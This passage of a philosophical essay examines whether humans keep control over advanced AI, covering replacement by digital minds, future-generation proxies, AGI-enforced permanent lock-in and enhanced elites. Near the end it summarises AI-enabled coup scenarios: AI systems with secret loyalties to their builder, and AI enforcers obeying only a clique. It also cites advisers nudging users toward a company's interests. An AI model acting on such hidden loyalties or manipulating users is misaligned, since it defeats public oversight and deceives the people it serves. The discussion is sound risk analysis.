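Finneron-Burns offers another reply, drawn from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It can matter to us whether humans or machines make scientific discoveries and write music, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the universe. The philosopher Julian Savulescu presses the objection that racists also appeal to kinship. Grau, in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against this comparison and against the charge that species membership is arbitrary.

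Kinship seems a good reason for people to want humans to continue and to keep a say in their own future. Parents can put their own children first without thinking that other children are worthless. But Finneron-Burns goes further and claims that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans simply to go extinct, which is hard to accept. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone next year, most people would probably rather leave behind kind and happy digital minds than a dead planet.

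The essay *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* makes the future's moral worth depend on whether we can recognise it as human. This standard would rule out many strange successors, but recognition is an unreliable guide to moral worth. In Yudkowsky's example, Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by parts of the America of 2000, and they would often have been wrong.

### Replacing everyone alive

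The most serious objection is that the wide definition can count the replacement of everyone alive as humanity's survival. Suppose an AI system painlessly kills all eight billion people and fills the future with wise, moral and happy digital minds. Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life would continue. If the future would contain 10 trillion equally good lives either way, the victims' lives would make up less than 0.1% of the total, so murdering every human being might not be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's preferred definition.

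A defender of Ord's definition can reply that the killing would still be an atrocity. Ord says he sets aside many terrible events because they fall short of destroying humanity's potential, and a doctor who classifies an injury as non-fatal isn't calling it harmless. This is a fair defence of the definition as a way to sort disasters, but not of "no existential catastrophe" as a standard of success, because a future that included the killing would meet that standard.

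Not every writer treats replacement as an atrocity. Finneron-Burns quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial beings would live much better lives than we do, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for them. A commenter on the forum post *There are two moral worldviews* argues that a supposedly sophisticated moral theory isn't sophisticated enough if it disregards living people's wish not to be replaced by AI.

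Supporters of the wide definition could meet the objection by adding a condition that new moral agents can join humanity but can replace its existing members only with those members' consent. Uploading everyone by agreement might then be acceptable, if people survive being uploaded, but the painless killing would not be. The condition would improve the definition but bring back the questions it seemed to avoid, about whose consent is needed, how many people have to agree, and whether they can agree on behalf of those who refuse.

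## Future generations: the Welsh commissioner and the UN declaration of 2024

People who haven't been born yet can't consent to being replaced, or to anything else, and they can't object to an AI system or correct it, so for now they control nothing. But decisions about advanced AI may shape their lives for centuries. A test of human control that ignored them would judge the whole future by what happens to people who see only its first few decades.

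A standard can count future people in three ways:

- **As beneficiaries.** Living people make every decision but have a duty to weigh the interests of those who come later.
- **As represented members.** A proxy who is alive now speaks, or even votes, on their behalf.
- **As later holders of power.** They have no say yet, but once they grow up they must be able to change what earlier people decided.

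The choice matters a great deal in the second test future, where nobody can undo the founding generation's rules. Later people would do well as beneficiaries if the rules were good, and they would have had some representation if a proxy had approved the rules, but they would never have any power over them.

### What the Welsh commissioner can demand

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* gave future generations an official proxy in Wales, the Future Generations Commissioner, to act as a "guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". As originally enacted, the Act lets the commissioner review whether a public body is taking proper account of the long-term effects of its actions. The body must provide the information the commissioner asks for, unless another law forbids it.

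The commissioner can then make recommendations, and the body must take all reasonable steps to follow them. It can refuse if it is satisfied that it has a good reason, or if it decides to deal with the matter another way. In either case it must publish its reasons. More than a year before each Welsh general election, the commissioner must also report on how public bodies should improve, so parties have time to read the report before they write their manifestos.

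None of these powers lets the commissioner block anything. If a council wanted to sell a wood to a developer and the commissioner recommended against it, the council could still sell, but it would first have to explain its decision in public.

Senedd Research's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* lists councils, health boards, national park authorities, the National Library and the Welsh Ministers among the bodies the duties cover. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Procuring well-being in Wales* (2021) reviewed how nine of these bodies buy goods and services. The commissioner used the same review power in the *Section 20 Review 2022* to examine how the Welsh Government was implementing the Act. This was awkward because ministers appoint the commissioner, although they must first consult a committee of the Welsh parliament.

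The best-known decision in which the office played a part was about the M4 relief road, a motorway the Welsh Government had planned to build south of Newport, across the wetlands of the Gwent Levels. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued publicly that it was the wrong way to spend the money. The inspector who ran the public inquiry recommended building it, but in June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of its cost and the damage it would do to the environment.

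Howe may have influenced Drakeford, since her arguments overlapped with his reasons. But environmental groups had made many of the same arguments for years, and others opposed the road mainly because it would cost well over a billion pounds. As commissioner, Howe had no power to stop Drakeford if he had wanted the road.

### A stronger office that did not last

Israel gave a similar office more leverage. In 2001 its parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information, give an opinion on bills in many fields, and ask for reasonable time to prepare that opinion. When the government was in a hurry to pass a bill, this last power let him delay it. Some members reportedly came to think he interfered too much in their work. When his five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor.

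Two offices are too few to prove much, but the Israeli case shows a difficulty that any such office faces. A proxy who can obstruct living politicians depends on those same politicians to keep the office open, and future people can't vote against anyone who abolishes it. The Welsh office may have survived partly because it can't block anything.

### Future people in declarations

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) at a summit in New York. It defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist", which leaves out today's children. Governments promise to safeguard the "needs and interests" of these generations through long-term planning, forecasts, impact assessments and better measures of progress than gross domestic product.

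That makes future people beneficiaries. One principle goes further and calls for persons with disabilities "of present and future generations" to be actively involved in decision-making, but the text doesn't explain how someone who doesn't yet exist could take part. It also doesn't commit to keeping important decisions reversible.

The declaration doesn't create a proxy either. The UN Secretary-General had proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations, but governments agreed only to "take note" of the proposal, which commits them to nothing. They did agree to review progress at the General Assembly's 83rd session, which starts in September 2028. The Welsh commissioner can demand papers from a minister and require a public answer, whereas the proposed envoy would have helped implement a declaration that governments carry out as they see fit.

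Statements about AI mention future people even more briefly. In July 2026 the participants in a meeting of Nobel laureates at the Vatican adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a statement on AI and nuclear weapons sometimes called the Rome Declaration. According to The Elders, a group of former leaders that also published the text, the signatories included Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege. In the preamble the signatories accept a responsibility toward future generations, and in the last line they warn that those generations' survival is at stake. The six principles in between don't mention future generations.

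One principle does say that young people must be empowered to deal with these threats, through education, mentorship and "inclusive participation", but young people are already alive and many can vote. The signatories also urge governments and developers to act "while the choice remains ours". People born in 2100 have a stake in whether they will still have that choice. The Pro-Human AI Declaration's principle against lock-in is more useful on this point because it at least protects humanity's future options.

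### Counting heads

The UN projects a world population of about 8.3 billion in 2026, with about 132 million births a year. At that rate, the number of people born after today will equal the number alive today in about 63 years (8,300 ÷ 132 ≈ 62.9). The number of births will change, however, and if it halved tomorrow, reaching that point would take about 126 years.

Over longer periods, people alive now become a small minority. If 132 million babies were born every year for the next 1,000 years, today's population would make up about 6% of everyone alive now or born in that time. At the same birth rate over a million years, roughly how long a typical mammal species lasts, today's population would make up about one person in 16,000.

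Suppose a standard gave each of these people an equal vote today, with proxies voting for those not yet born. Counting only the next 1,000 years, the proxies would hold 94% of the votes. They could outvote everyone alive on any issue, including AI, and whoever appointed them would control the outcome. The number of people still to be born is a good reason to take future people's interests seriously, but using it to weight today's votes would give power to a few living people.

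Giving proxies a fixed share, such as a tenth of the seats in a parliament, would avoid this. But the headcount is no basis for choosing a tenth rather than a fifth or a half. The share would have to come from a political bargain in which future people could not take part.

Another way to treat people in different centuries as equals is to give each of them a vote during their own lifetime. In 2089, when the 63 years are up, the youngest voters of 2026, aged 18 then, will be 81, and nearly all voters will be people who had no vote in 2026. Under this approach, present voters could decide anything that later voters could change, such as a tax or a speed limit, but would have much less right to set a rule that the voters of 2089 could not change. It doesn't require anyone to guess how many people will ever live.

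### How advanced AI could make rules permanent

No rule has yet been permanent, because rules need people to enforce them and people change. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought report, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make permanent rules technologically feasible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to want permanent rules.

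Their argument has three parts:

1. **Preserving the rules.** A written constitution records only a little of what its authors thought, so later judges have to interpret it. With AGI, founders could store entire minds that had learned their intentions in detail, and ask those minds about new cases. Error-correcting codes, which detect and repair damaged data, could keep the copies accurate for millions of years, and storing copies around the world would protect them from local disasters.
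2. **Carrying them out.** AI systems that shared the founders' goals would replace officials, police and soldiers. Their goals might drift as they learned, so the institution would often reset them to a tested state. For an important decision it could start several fresh copies of the original system, explain the case to each in a different way and compare their answers.
3. **Preventing disruption.** An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons, setting up a rival power or escaping into space.

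Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure about keeping AI systems loyal, because nobody can rule out every source of drift. If drift remained a worry, the institution could forbid the technological research and philosophical arguments that might cause it. This would keep the rules the same but give up a lot of progress.

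The table sets out what has changed governments in the past, and why they think each cause might disappear.

| Source of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government, which would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI leaders that never age |
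| New technology | The printing press helped spread Protestantism | A ruler too dominant for any invention to threaten, or a world with nothing major left to invent |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or decline to stop one | AI systems doing the soldiers' jobs |

The row on ageing may matter less than it seems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways. The last row looks more important, because a ruler whose army can't refuse orders no longer needs anybody's cooperation.

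An ordinary constitution differs mainly in that living people enforce it. The American one is hard to amend, since it takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But judges can reinterpret an old clause, officials can refuse to carry it out, and in the last resort people can replace the whole document. Even a clause that forbids its own amendment depends on people who could ignore it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares checking with the original AGI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, two of the American founders, to interpret their constitution. Unlike the ghosts, the AGI could also command the police to enforce its interpretation.

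Enforcement by AGI doesn't have to produce lock-in. An AGI that faithfully enforced the American constitution would also enforce its article on amendments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting. Later generations lose the power to change the institution only if its founders leave them no approved way to do it, or one they can't use in practice.

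Power could also become permanent gradually. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who are secure for only ten years. They use those years to make themselves secure for another 20, then use the 20 to gain 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It is a reason to be wary of emergency powers over AI even when they have an expiry date, because the people who hold them may be able to extend it.

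### Doubts about permanent rules

People had doubted such arguments before the report came out. Holden Karnofsky, whose essays argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his own coverage of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that a long life does not make values stable. Cities, clubs and firms can outlive everyone in them and still change their values, and software needs constant repair although it never ages.

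Hanson is right about immortality by itself, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also rely on the ability to reset officials to the opinions they held on their first day, which a city can't do. Hanson also points out that any ruler of Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but that would be too late to help the voters of 2089.

A more recent objection concerns AI systems that build their own successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could promise other countries that its AI systems would never help to trample on them. Each system would have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee. But developers already struggle to steer one system's behaviour reliably, and steering a long line of systems would presumably be harder. The guarantee would also mean suppressing people's ability to change an AI system's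 goals, so founders who tried to make their rules permanent might leave a dangerous mistake that no one could correct.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman could reply that a dominant institution could keep using human-level systems that it understood well instead of building better ones. This reply works only for an institution without serious competitors, because rivals would put it under pressure to upgrade.

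In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks agriculture arose this way. In principle, a world government, strong coordination between countries or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future, and he finds it hard to see what else could. Yet MacAskill lists concentrated global power and a lasting advantage for defenders among the things that could entrench whoever is in charge. Later generations could therefore lose control either because someone had fixed the rules permanently or because nobody could enforce any, and measures against one danger may increase the other.

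Permanent lock-in is plausible but unproven, though lock-in doesn't have to last a million years to matter for a human-control test. A regime that nobody could remove for 200 years would be brief on the timescale Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider, but several generations would spend their whole lives under it.

### Whether proxies speak only for themselves

A sceptic might say that a commissioner for future generations is just a living person with opinions. One commissioner could support a nuclear power station because it would spare later generations some global warming, while another could oppose it because it would leave them radioactive waste. Both could claim to speak for future people, who could not contradict either of them. A child's guardian also acts without instructions, but the child may later be old enough to object.

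The Welsh Act does little to answer this. Ministers choose the commissioner, and the advisory panel includes the commissioners for children, older people and the Welsh language, as well as people from trade unions and business. These are sensible people to consult, but they represent groups that exist now.

Still, some guesses about future people are safe. People in 2200 will need clean water, and hardly any of them will want a government they can't remove. A proxy can defend these interests without knowing future people's tastes. An ancient Greek proxy trying to pass on Greek values might have asked for glorious deaths in battle, but could instead have asked that later people be free to decide for themselves.

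Proxies are therefore more trustworthy when they try to keep a choice open than when they make it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses deliberately postponing irreversible decisions, and lists the legal rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space among the decisions that may have lasting effects. A proxy with a power of delay like Shoham's, but limited to such decisions, would have a job that a living person can know enough to do. Living voters would keep their usual say over everything else. Delay could also do harm, since digital beings might suffer in the meantime, so the proxy should be able to force a second vote but not to postpone a decision forever.

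### Who will exist depends on what people choose

Suppose voters in 2030 choose between a permanent constitution for AI and one that later people can amend. Their choice changes which jobs people take, where they live and whom they meet. If a couple conceives a month later as a result, they have a different child. After a few generations, probably no one alive under one constitution would have been born under the other.

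If a woman born in 2150 under the permanent constitution has a life worth living, she can't truthfully say that the constitution made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It is a difficulty for anyone who thinks of future people as beneficiaries and takes harming them to mean making particular people worse off than they would have been.

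It is also awkward for proxies, who can't know whom they represent until voters have made the decision the proxies are supposed to advise on. Goodin found the same circularity with living voters and responded by including everyone a decision might possibly affect. Applied to future people, his answer includes vast numbers who will never exist, whatever anyone decides.

The problem is a much weaker objection to the claim that later people should hold power. A man born into slavery may exist only because his parents were enslaved on the same plantation, but he can still object to being a slave. His complaint is about how other people treat him, so he doesn't need to compare his life with one he might otherwise have had. The woman born in 2150 can likewise object to living under rules she can't change. People in 2030 can foresee that somebody will be in her position without knowing who it will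 be.

This answer is less convincing if the founders can also decide what later people will want. MacAskill expects that most new beings will be AI systems with preferences chosen by their designers, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who controlled that process wouldn't need to spy on anyone, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also mentions that technology could make it possible to shape the preferences of future generations.

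The usual idea of lock-in doesn't cover these citizens, because they might be free to vote the dictator out every year and never choose to. For cases like this, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by how far the range of likely futures has narrowed, whether or not anyone still has the option to change course. A human-control test that counts later people as holders of power needs a similar addition. It should cover whether they could come to want something different as well as whether they could then get it. Parents have always influenced what their children want, but children often reject what they are taught, and a designer might be able to prevent that.

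### Every generation binds the next

A defender of permanent rules can fairly point out that everyone inherits things they didn't choose. People are born into a language, a national debt and a climate that earlier people changed, and they can't bring back an extinct species. The defender can then ask why rules about AI should be different.

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living. He used mortality tables to estimate that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that constitutions and laws, unlike other inheritances, should all expire after that time. Madison replied that later people also benefit from what earlier people do, for instance when a debt pays for improvements, and that constant expiry would make government unstable. Most countries have sided with Madison and keep old laws in force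 until someone repeals them. This also leaves the living in charge, provided that repeal is a real possibility.

Some binding is unavoidable, as the objection shows, but not all binding is equally bad. A debt leaves later people with less money, but they can still decide what to do about it. The extinction of a species does permanent damage, but it removes only one option. A permanent rule enforced by loyal machines could take a whole class of decisions away from later people, including the decision to abandon the rule as a mistake.

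Some irreversible acts may protect later people's power. The laureates at the Vatican called for the "irreversible elimination" of nuclear weapons. That would take one option away from later governments, but it could prevent a war that might leave later people with almost no options. A permanent ban on any regime that can't be removed would also rule out one choice to protect many others. In a passage that Hanson quotes, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

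Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce such a ban could itself become a regime that nobody can remove. This danger is real, and it is greatest if the enforcers are AI systems that answer only to the founders. Later voters would need the power to replace the enforcers and amend the rules, but a majority with both powers could also repeal the ban and install its own permanent regime. Requiring two successive generations of voters to approve any repeal would make this harder but not impossible.

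## Control by a cognitively enhanced minority

The right to amend the rules for AI protects later voters only if they can understand what they are voting on. If technology made a few people far more intelligent than the rest, most voters might be unable to follow the arguments. Some people in the AI industry nevertheless want to raise human intelligence because they doubt humans can otherwise keep up with machines.

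People who had enhanced their minds would still belong to humanity. A woman with an implant that tripled her memory would have the same parents, passport and vote as before, and hardly anyone would stop counting her as human. The dispute is therefore mostly about the sufficiency rule, which sets how much of the population must share control. If she and a few others like her ran the world, humans would be in control, but the rest of humanity might have no share in it.

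### The argument for merging with AI

In the best-known version of the proposal, *The Merge* (2017), Altman argued that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can. He thought a merge of humans and machines was probably the best outcome, and wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He left the form of the merge open, suggesting that people might put electrodes in their brains or just become close friends with a chatbot.

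Altman's argument supports a merge that includes everyone. If only some people merged, there would again be two groups, and by his reasoning they would compete for dominance. *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, identifies an "assumption of scale" in this kind of writing, which tends to present the merge as inevitable and universal.

Altman also thought the merge had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. But these are examples of people losing control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because someone whose phone sets their goals has less control, however capable the phone is. A merge could therefore reduce people's control even as it made them more capable.

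The essay *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to imagine how humans will keep "our collective grasp on the world" without a faster fusion of people and machines. If only a minority were enhanced, some humans would have that grasp, but whether it was collective would depend on what everyone else could do about the minority's decisions.

Altman now talks more about tools. In a 1 May post quoted by The Nation (2026), he said that OpenAI wants to "augment and elevate people", not replace them. OpenAI has also funded a more literal kind of merge. According to its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), it joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, a laboratory developing brain-computer interfaces that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity.

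### Choosing embryos for intelligence

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. Companies now offer to rank the embryos with polygenic scores, which add up thousands of small genetic influences on a trait.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work, they simulated 10 million couples and found that picking the best of ten embryos would add an average of 11.5 IQ points over picking one at random. They assumed that a couple's embryos differ with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 11.5 points.

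That figure assumes a test that can identify the best embryo, and no such test existed. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of selection over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic. A 2019 study in *Cell* used the scores available by then to estimate a gain of about 3 points with ten embryos, or 2.5 with five.

In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics claimed much more. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company advertised "14 IQ points", but this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points. The arithmetic is plausible if the company's main input is right. Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, a correlation of about 0.44. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 10.6 points, the gain is 1.54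 × 0.44 × 10.6, or about 7.

Critics doubt the predicted IQ gains. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an earlier essay, calculated that choosing among ten embryos with even the best possible score of this kind would gain about 6 points, and that existing scores were much less accurate. It adds that one person's results on IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average. Nucleus adjusted its figure upwards because the test it used is unreliable, a standard correction that may explain part of the difference. But the advertising industry's watchdog found that the company had not shown it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ, and recommended that it stop implying it could. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

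Even if Nucleus is right, a 7-point gain in IQ would not create a ruling class. A group of selected children who would otherwise have averaged 100 would average 107, which is higher than about 68% of people. A small shift in an average can multiply the number of extreme cases, so roughly four times as many of these children would score above 145. But if IQ follows a normal curve, about 11 million people worldwide already score that high, and few people think they should be in charge.

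Wealth, ancestry and country also affect who can benefit from embryo selection. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, report that one IVF cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars in the United States and that testing adds thousands more. The scores work less well for people without European ancestry. Martschenko and Trejo also report that Britain, Germany and France ban the practice, though with loopholes. According to the Brazilian report *QI antes do nascimento?* (Exame, 2026), only 2.8% of babies born in the United States come from IVF, and many couples get just two or three viable embryos per cycle.

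### The wait for a selected child to grow up

A child whose embryo is implanted in October 2026 will be born in July 2027 and become an adult in July 2045. If the child goes into AI research and finishes training at 28, it will be 2055.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). The child would be about two in 2029 and would turn 18 in 2045. In a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, when the child would turn 20. Either forecast could be badly wrong, but selection could help humans keep up during the transition only if AI progress were much slower than both forecasts suggest.

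Repeating embryo selection in a laboratory could produce larger gains. Shulman and Bostrom describe how scientists might turn stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, cross them to make new embryos, and select again. Each round would take about six months or less. Five rounds, a pregnancy and a childhood would take about 21 years, so even if the method worked safely in humans today, the first people it produced would reach adulthood around the start of 2048.

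*New Paper*, a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, called this one of the few technologies that might raise intelligence enough to change the odds of a good outcome from AI. It left open whether the odds would improve or worsen, because wiser people might be more likely to build AI safely, but cleverer people might also build dangerous AI sooner.

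### Brain implants and AI assistants

An implant would avoid the wait because it could go into an adult. Sequoia Capital's investor page *Neuralink* describes the company's aim as restoring autonomy to people with unmet medical needs now and unlocking "human potential tomorrow". IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026) quotes Neuralink's founder, Elon Musk, as saying that implants will at some point be "augmenting intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically".

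So far Neuralink has worked on medical needs. The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients* reports that 21 people had enrolled two years after human trials began, and that patients use the device to control computers and robotic limbs. Musk promised "high-volume production" in 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. Being able to move a cursor by thinking is valuable to a paralysed man, but it doesn't improve his reasoning. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, find it unclear how such devices would lead to superhuman intelligence.

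AI assistants are much further along, and an adult can start using one today and get a better one within months. Erler and Müller observe that people often distinguish real enhancements from mere tools. A calculator gives the right answer without making anyone better at arithmetic, and an AI adviser may not make its user any wiser. Erler and Müller use the broader term "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves decisions, whether or not it changes the person. The broader term is more useful for a test of control, because a minister with a brilliant adviser can outmanoeuvre her rivals without being brilliant herself.

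Access to these assistants is unequal. Many are free, but heavier use and stronger models usually cost money, and a developer's staff can use a new model before anyone else. An assistant can also serve someone other than its user. Erler and Müller warn that a company might program an adviser to nudge people towards choices that benefit the company. Someone who relies on it might then look enhanced while the company sets some of that person's goals.

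None of these routes has yet produced a group that everyone else cannot follow. Uploading would be another route if a copied brain could run faster than a biological one. The philosophical arguments about such a group apply whichever route creates it.

### Whether ordinary people would still count as competent

Suppose one per cent of humanity, about 83 million people, has become far more intelligent than anyone alive today and directs the world's AI systems. These people are honest, mean well, and are nearly always right. They order every hospital to stop using a popular diagnostic system, and say that an unenhanced person would need several lifetimes to learn why.

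In a 2009 essay, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. Courts sometimes appoint guardians to make decisions for adults with intellectual disabilities. If the gap in ability between those adults and their neighbours justifies this, an equally large gap between enhanced and unenhanced people might justify appointing guardians for the unenhanced.

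The usual reply is that competence has a threshold. A tenant who understands a lease well enough to sign it has as much right to do so as a law professor who understands it perfectly. Wikler answers that the threshold depends partly on how hard society makes everyday tasks. People design leases, tax forms and bank accounts for minds like their own. If enhanced people redesigned them for minds like theirs, everyone else could fall below the threshold without becoming less intelligent.

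This is a serious warning about a world in which most people are enhanced. It gives much less support to an enhanced one per cent, because 99 people would have to live with leases they cannot understand for the convenience of one, when the obvious remedy is to keep the leases simple.

AI may be different, since the systems could be hard to understand regardless of what people prefer. But guardianship is a poor model for governing them. A guardian manages one person's affairs, and a court can dismiss a guardian who does it badly. If the enhanced one per cent were everyone's guardians and only enhanced judges could assess their work, the enhanced would be supervising themselves.

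### Whether enhancement could create a higher moral status

One could also argue that enhanced people would matter more morally than everyone else. Most people think humans have a higher moral status than dogs, and many would attribute this to humans' greater mental abilities. A being whose abilities exceeded ours as much as ours exceed a dog's might then seem to have a higher moral status than we do.

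Another philosopher, Allen Buchanan, was sceptical of this idea in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats personhood as a threshold that a being crosses by having capacities such as the ability to give and respond to reasons. On this view, someone who reasons faster is no more of a person than anyone else, just as a chess grandmaster is no more of a person than a novice. To show that a higher status exists, someone would have to describe a new capacity that makes a difference in kind, and Buchanan doubts that anyone has.

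Ordinary people can object to the order about hospitals, demand an explanation and hold the one per cent to their promises, while a dog can do none of this. This difference gives some support to Buchanan's view that the highest threshold lies just below humans. A sceptic might still fairly suspect that humans put it there because it suits them, just as dogs might have put it lower if they could draw the line, and nobody can prove that no higher threshold exists.

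Even if cognitively enhanced people had a higher moral status, it wouldn't obviously entitle them to rule. It might give them a stronger claim to protection, so that rescuers should save them first from a fire, but people can benefit from protection without having authority over others.

Buchanan separates this question from the more practical danger that ordinary people could lose some of their rights even if everyone's moral status stayed equal. Enhanced people might wrongly believe they were superior, or work and politics might become too complicated for others to take part. This danger should carry more weight in a human-control test, because ordinary people would lose their share of control whether or not a philosopher could justify the loss.

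### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what governments should do, but he denies that this gives them authority over anyone. Similarly, a doctor who is certain that a patient needs surgery may not operate if the patient understands the risks and refuses.

Estlund adds that political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, but Estlund objects that they may share biases that nobody has yet identified, and that these could do more harm than their education does good. The one per cent might have a similar problem. If most of them came from families that could afford IVF or implants, they might predict an economic policy's effects very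 well and still fail to notice that it favoured families like theirs.

Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) is the main reply to Estlund. It compares voters to a jury. A defendant has a right not to be imprisoned by jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to be governed by the decisions of incompetent voters. His argument is more persuasive for AI than for most policies, because a bad vote on tax can be reversed at the next election and a bad vote on a dangerous AI system might not be. If the 99% voted to keep a diagnostic system that was about to kill its patients, the patients could reasonably object to the decision.

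Brennan's argument gives the one per cent a good claim to be heard, and perhaps to delay a reckless decision, but not to stay in power for as long as they like. They would know more about what AI systems will do, but ordinary people would still know a great deal about how they want to live. Many decisions about AI depend on both kinds of knowledge. An enhanced economist could predict what happens to a town when machines take over its work, but she couldn't tell from that whether its residents would rather have the jobs or the money.

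### How the rest could share control

The doctor in Estlund's example can operate if the patient agrees. Similarly, the 99% could agree to let the 1% direct AI, and this would be delegation rather than a loss of control. But consent that nobody could later withdraw would be another form of lock-in, so the consent would have to expire or be revocable.

Opening enhancement to everyone would also help, because an elite that anyone could join would be less likely to develop interests of its own. A government could subsidise assistants, and perhaps implants. Embryo selection can't enhance adults, so open access to it would mean only that their children might join. Some people would refuse an implant because of their religion or the risk of surgery. They would still have to live under the decisions made about AI, so their say in those decisions shouldn't depend on accepting one.

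The one per cent could give reasons that others can assess, even if nobody else can follow the full argument. Airline passengers, for example, know how often planes crash even though they don't understand the control software. The one per cent could publish predictions before each order takes effect, such as how many misdiagnoses the ban on the hospital system will prevent, and an unenhanced auditor could check them afterwards. Erler and Müller want AI advisers to justify every recommendation in detail, and people could demand the same of enhanced officials. But officials clever enough to do this may also be able to make a bad reason sound good.

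The power to remove the one per cent matters most, because it doesn't rely on their goodwill. Central banks work roughly like this. Few British voters could follow the Bank of England's economic models, but Parliament gave the bank its independence and can take it back, and the government sets the inflation target. In Chin and colleagues' terms, experts run the control loop and elected politicians can reset the goal.

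But a group much cleverer than the electorate might talk voters out of removing it every time. Fixed terms would help, because they end however persuasive the group is. So would rival groups of enhanced people, because an opposition party with enhanced advisers could point out tricks that ordinary voters would miss. If the 99% had these safeguards and occasionally used them, the world would still have an intellectual elite, but not one with sole control. In the third test future, everyone else can object but can't overrule, so the last and most important of these conditions is missing.

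### What enhancement adds to an AI-enabled coup

A group doesn't need to be unusually intelligent to take over with AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three developments that could let a few people, or even one person, seize power:

- AI systems could replace soldiers and officials and be loyal only to the head of an institution. A president could then give illegal orders without worrying that anyone would refuse.
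- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve the public. If an army adopted them, they might obey their builder at the decisive moment.
- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that surpasses top experts at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and designing weapons.

*AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters and warns that such coups could happen even in established democracies.

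Such a clique would differ from the enhanced one per cent in several ways.

| | Clique with exclusive AI | Enhanced one per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Possibly one person | About 83 million people |
| Source of the advantage | AI systems that obey the clique | Members' own minds or implants, plus any AI systems they direct |
| How others could reduce it | Share the AI systems or take them away | Enhance more people |
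| Likely justification | An emergency, or the leader's office | Better judgement |

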